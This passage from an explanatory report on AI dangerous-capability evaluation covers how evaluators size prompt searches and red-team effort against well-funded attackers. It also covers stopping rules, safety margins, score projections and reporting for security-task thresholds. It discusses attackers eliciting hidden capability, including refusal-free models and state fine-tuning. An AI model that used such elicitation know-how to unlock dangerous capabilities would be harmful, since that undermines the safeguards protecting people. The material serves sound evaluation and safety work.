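which can be as high as 25%. With ten such attackers searching independently, the worst case is 72%. An evaluator who runs three searches against a single attacker reduces the worst case from 25% to about 11%, but has then spent three times as much as the attacker.

### Exceed the attacker's effort

Shah and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which the evaluator puts in more "quality-weighted" effort than the attacker probably would. They think this rule would probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. Evaluators also couldn't afford it if they had to match the most capable states dollar for dollar, since half of RAND's highest budget is $500 million.

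Because the rule is "quality-weighted", an evaluator can spend less than an attacker if its search achieves more per dollar. The evaluator may have expert graders, realistic practice tasks and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals waste half of an attacker's rollouts and a poor verifier makes the other half only half as useful. An evaluator with neither problem would get four times as much from each dollar, so $25,000 of testing would match $100,000 of attacking. An evaluator could estimate the real figure by running the same search with and without each advantage.

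Attackers also have advantages, since there may be many of them and they have longer to search. If 500 people each spent $5,000 and shared everything they learned, their combined search would be worth $2.5 million. An evaluator with a fourfold advantage would still need $625,000 to match it. A state may also have better material. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a private database of vulnerabilities, which could let a state fine-tune a model better than the evaluator can. The paper recommends setting a more conservative capability threshold to account for this.

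Evaluators can also make up for a smaller budget by making the test easier. When Google DeepMind tests safeguards, it gives the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses, because a real attacker might try much harder than the red team. In a capability test, the evaluator could give the model hints. If the model still fails after being given the first half of an attack, that is stronger evidence of inability than another few hundred failed prompts. If it succeeds, the result is ambiguous, because the search might never have found what the hint supplied.

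### Search until the curve is flat

An evaluator who can't estimate the attacker's budget could keep searching for better prompts until the score stops rising, as Wei and colleagues recommend for repeated and longer attempts. This requires only the model's own results. If ten times the effort doesn't raise the score, it matters less whether the attacker has $100,000 or $1 million.

However, a curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to the model's limits, such as the optimizer getting stuck on one approach. A spending cap can also hide further improvement. When Kassianik and colleagues replayed a run by DeepSeek v4 Pro with lower spending limits, the score hardly changed. They warn against concluding that the model can't benefit from a larger budget, because the original run also had a low limit.

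Sometimes a larger budget makes little difference. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model, "Model E", that regularly ran out of tokens on security puzzles. A much larger budget barely improved its success rate, even though running out of tokens suggested that it needed one. The evaluator could only learn this by testing the larger budget.

On other tasks the curve may never flatten within an affordable range. AISI tested seven models on simulated networks and observed no plateau as it raised the token budget. METR (2024) suggests allowing each attempt at least twice as much spending on compute as the human labor for the task would cost. For a 20-hour network attack at $150 an hour, that is $6,000, or about 70 times the $85 that a 100-million-token attempt cost with Claude Opus. Basing the limit on labor costs makes some economic sense, because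 an attacker who had to pay much more for the model could hire a person instead, if someone with the right skills were willing.

An evaluator can therefore learn more from a rising curve than from a flat one. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the search was too small to find the model's limit. The evaluator still has to check why a flat curve stopped rising.

### Stop when the decision is settled

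The evaluator doesn't need to find the model's exact limit if the decision is already clear. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) calls for sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks results as they arrive and stops under a rule suited to the test's purpose. Suppose the threshold is 50% and an agent succeeds on 2 of its first 20 attempts. The 95% upper limit on its success rate with that prompt is about 28%, so more attempts with it would probably not change the decision. Measuring the rate to within 2.5 percentage points would take about 550 attempts.

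METR proposes a version of this rule. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of every task, the evaluator runs them all again, and repeats this until the whole interval lies below the threshold or the evaluator decides to treat the model as having crossed it.

An evaluator can stop searching once a score exceeds the threshold, provided that the successes are genuine and hold up on held-out tasks. If the score is below the threshold, the evaluator can stop only if it would stay below after adding a safety margin and the further gain a larger search might find. Trying the most promising setups first therefore makes sense, because an early success makes the remaining runs unnecessary.

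The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the prompts that the evaluator ran, so it leaves out the elicitation gap. The evaluator can partly correct for this by applying the rule to a projected score at the attacker's budget. METR's 2024 protocol includes a similar adjustment.

Checking the results repeatedly also tempts evaluators to stop at the first favorable one. METR therefore requires a correction for early stopping. If the evaluator plans five checks, a simple correction is to use a 99% interval at each, which keeps the overall chance of error at or below 5%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that evaluators should agree on the capability threshold while designing the test, rather than debate it once results are coming in.

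### Weigh another dollar against the harm

The last rule is to keep searching while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose another $10,000 of searching has a 1% chance of finding a prompt that gets the model over the threshold, and that this discovery would lead to safeguards that avert an expected $5 million of harm. The search is worth 1% of $5 million, or $50,000, so the evaluator should continue. Spending another $10,000 stops being worthwhile when the chance of a discovery falls below 0.2%.

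In principle this is the most complete of the rules, because it accounts for both the size of the harm and the odds of finding anything. In practice nobody knows either number well, and a very large harm can justify spending almost indefinitely. If the possible loss is $10 billion, even a one-in-a-million chance of averting it justifies another $10,000.

The rule is more useful for comparing the search with other options, including adopting safeguards without further testing. Suppose a $100,000 search has a 30% chance of clearing a borderline model. If safeguards would cost the developer $200,000, the search saves an expected $60,000, so adopting them without the search is cheaper. If they would cost $1 million, the search saves an expected $300,000 and is worth running. OpenAI likewise tightened Astra's security before it had reached a firm conclusion about the model.

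A developer may also stop searching too soon, because it pays for the search and the delay while other people would suffer most of the harm. Society could set a limit on the risk instead of letting the developer weigh more searching against that harm. METR gives the example of a 1% limit on the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe over its lifetime, which might require a limit of 0.1% for the next few increases in scale. An evaluator would still have to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe, and METR did not feel able to defend a general method for this.

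### A worked example: 38% against a threshold of 50%

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model can solve 50% of a set of security tasks. An evaluator runs three searches and scores the best prompt from each on held-out tasks. The model scores 22% after a $100 search, 30% after $1,000 and 38% after $10,000. Each tenfold increase in spending has added 8 points. If the trend continues, the score after a search costing B dollars is

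22 + 8 × log₁₀(B/100).

An attacker with $100,000 would reach 46%, and one with $1 million would reach 54%. The trend crosses the threshold at about $316,000. The evaluator therefore can't use the $10,000 test to clear the model for the $1 million attacker, even though the measured score is 12 points below the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the slope, which is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. The next table varies only the slope and keeps the measured score at 38%.

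| Slope | Score at $100,000 | Score at $1 million | Budget that reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 42% | 46% | $10 million |
| 6 points | 44% | 50% | $1 million |
| 8 points | 46% | 54% | $316,000 |
| 10 points | 48% | 58% | $158,000 |
| 12 points | 50% | 62% | $100,000 |

A change of 4 points in either direction moves the crossing point from $100,000 to $10 million. With 100 held-out tasks, an error that large could easily arise by chance. If the three scores have independent errors and each task gets one attempt per score, the 95% range for the projection is 32% to 60% for the $100,000 attacker and 34% to 74% for the $1 million attacker.

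More attempts would narrow these ranges. To bring the one-sided 95% upper limit for the $100,000 attacker down to 50%, the evaluator would need about 880 attempts at each of the three budgets. These would cost about $1,100 in total at $0.42 per attempt, or $26,400 at $10, compared with $11,100 for the searches. The evaluator would also need to repeat the searches, because an unlucky search would still distort the trend.

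Three points are also too few to establish the shape of the curve. If each further gain were half the one before, the score would rise to 42% and then 44%, and would never exceed 46%. A new scaffold could instead suddenly double the score. Slopes also vary. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. For Model E, the slope was close to zero. Both cases concern tokens per attempt, so an evaluator can't apply either slope to a prompt search, and has to measure the slope for the model and kind of budget in question.

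The quality of the search also matters. If each of the evaluator's dollars achieves as much as four of the attacker's, the $10,000 search is equivalent to $40,000 of the attacker's spending. An attacker who spends $1 million then has 25 times the evaluator's effort instead of 100 times, and the projected score falls from 54% to about 49%. That drop would be enough to reverse the decision, but nobody has measured the four-to-one ratio it assumes.

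### How large the safety margin should be

The safety margin can combine these uncertainties. If b is the slope, A the attacker's budget, E the evaluator's budget and q the evaluator's advantage per dollar, one version is

margin = b × log₁₀(A/qE) + allowance for chance + allowance for later improvement.

For the $100,000 attacker, with no advantage per dollar, the first term is 8 points. With 880 attempts at each budget, the allowance for chance is about 4 points. A year of falling costs, at the rate estimated earlier, adds 3.6 points. The total is nearly 16 points, so the model fails at 38% and would have to score about 34% or less to be clear for a year.

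Better methods could add more to the third term than cheaper rollouts do. METR ran the GPT-4 experiments described earlier partly to estimate the gain from better methods. METR says the safety margin has to cover improvements made by the developer before the next evaluation and by outsiders, especially if someone steals the weights. In those experiments, OpenAI's post-training had raised the score about three times as much as METR's further work did. A margin based only on METR's gain would be too small for a model whose developer is still training it.

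Some developers express the margin in other units. Shah and colleagues describe safety buffers measured in effective compute or months. The developer chooses a test result that indicates the model is still that far from the threshold, which leaves time to prepare safeguards. This suits a developer that tests successively larger models, but a buffer in months doesn't help if the current model already crosses the threshold with a better prompt.

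The exact budget would matter less if a model scored far below the threshold for danger. In 2024, METR suggested that a model with a time horizon under one hour, as measured by METR's own method, was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe from autonomous action. Few frontier models are now far below that threshold. On AISI's cybersecurity measure, which differs from METR's, the strongest models exceed one hour even with a small token budget.

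### Making a limited budget go further

Searching on a cheaper model, as described earlier, can reduce the cost several-fold. The evaluator can also search on cheaper tasks and concentrate on those the model almost solves. Suppose a model always solves 30 of 100 tasks, comes close on another 30 and makes no progress on the remaining 40. If all tasks cost the same, searching only on the 30 it almost solves cuts the cost of testing each prompt by 70%. The evaluator should still try the best prompts on the hardest 40, because those may include the attacks that matter most.

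Evaluators can also reuse prompts from earlier tests. A $30,000 search costs $6,000 per model if evaluators use its results for five models. But a new model may need different instructions, as GPT-5.4's poor results in CORE-Agent suggest. Old prompts are a good starting point for a new search but can't replace it.

A single long run can supply several points on the cost curve, as in the replays by Kassianik and colleagues. An evaluator can do the same with a prompt search by saving the best prompt found after spending $100, $1,000 and $10,000, then scoring all three. One $10,000 search then replaces three separate ones, although an unlucky start will affect all three scores.

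Another way to save money is to use optstop, AISI's tool for ending tests early, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). As results come in, the tool updates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate, for individual tasks and for groups of tasks. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when further results have almost stopped narrowing it.

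Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, mostly with 200 tasks and ten repetitions each. It would have cut the planned trials by 57% to 97%. The final scores differed from the full runs' scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. For pass-or-fail scoring, which most security puzzles use, the reduction was 59% to 84%, which would save $11,800 to $16,800 on 2,000 attempts at $10 each.

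These figures come from public tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, not from long agent tasks. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that an evaluation with only five or ten planned attempts per task has less to cut. However, each attempt that is cut may be expensive.

optstop needs particular care when successes are rare. If an agent succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, about 37% of 200-attempt runs would contain no successes, and their results would look very consistent. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop delays stopping by treating the interval as five times wider than it is. The nine main tests did not trigger this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. In a simulation of the pass-or-fail method, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An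 evaluator who needs an upper bound should therefore not rely on the interval alone.

Simpler stopping rules can be riskier. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its Inspect software, suggests skipping the remaining repetitions of a task once the model has consistently passed or failed it. That is sensible for an ordinary benchmark, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it is safer to stop early after successes and move the saved attempts to the tasks that keep failing. If an attack works 10% of the time, an evaluator who stops after five straight failures has a 59% chance of dropping the task before seeing a success.

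### What to report and when to test again

For the worked example, a useful report would include the following.

| Item | What the evaluator would report |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Budget, skill and time available, all chosen before testing |
| Search | $10,000, with the number of prompts, scaffolds and restarts |
| Limits on each attempt | Tokens, rounds, cost and running time |
| Scores | 22%, 30% and 38% on held-out tasks, the number of attempts behind each, and the starting prompt's score |
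| Projection | 46% at $100,000 and 54% at $1 million, with the ranges and the assumed slope |
| Stopping | The planned rule, and when and why testing stopped |
| Decision | Not cleared for the $1 million attacker |

AISI argues that evaluators should publish the whole curve of score against budget, especially if the score may still be rising, because a single score doesn't show the effect of the budget. Publishing the limits on each attempt also lets readers tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a restricted test. Others can inspect the log that optstop keeps of stopping decisions.

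Some of this information could help an attacker, especially the winning prompt. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends giving independent reviewers a full account of the elicitation, with transcripts. The public version could then leave out the prompt. Zhang proposes a public registry that records the assumed attacker before the results are known, so a developer can't choose a weaker attacker after seeing a high score.

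The evaluator can also calculate when a result will be out of date. In the example, the attacker with $100,000 reaches 46% now and would need 3.2 times as much effort to reach 50%. If the cost of a rollout halves every eight months, $100,000 will buy that much effort in about 13 months. This is the latest sensible date for a new test, because the calculation leaves no allowance for chance or better methods.

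Some events should prompt a new test sooner, such as a much better public scaffold, a large price cut, a new version of the model or a decision to offer fine-tuning. The first check can be cheap. For a new scaffold, the evaluator could use it to run the ten best saved prompts on the 30 tasks that the model almost solved, which would cost $3,000 at $10 per attempt. A clear improvement would justify a full search. For a model with published weights, the original safety margin has to cover every later improvement.

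METR suggests that a developer whose new score reaches the level of concern will often do better to pause and build a more thorough evaluation than to adopt expensive safeguards immediately. METR also warns that a developer under pressure could design the new evaluation to produce the answer it wants. Independent experts would therefore need to examine both the new evaluation and its results.

Re-testing also lets the evaluator check the safety margin. METR recommends comparing projected scores with what models later achieve. If the evaluator projected 46% for a $100,000 search and another team reaches 52% by spending the same amount, the projection was 6 points too low. After several such comparisons, the evaluator could base the margin on the size of past errors instead of an assumed slope.
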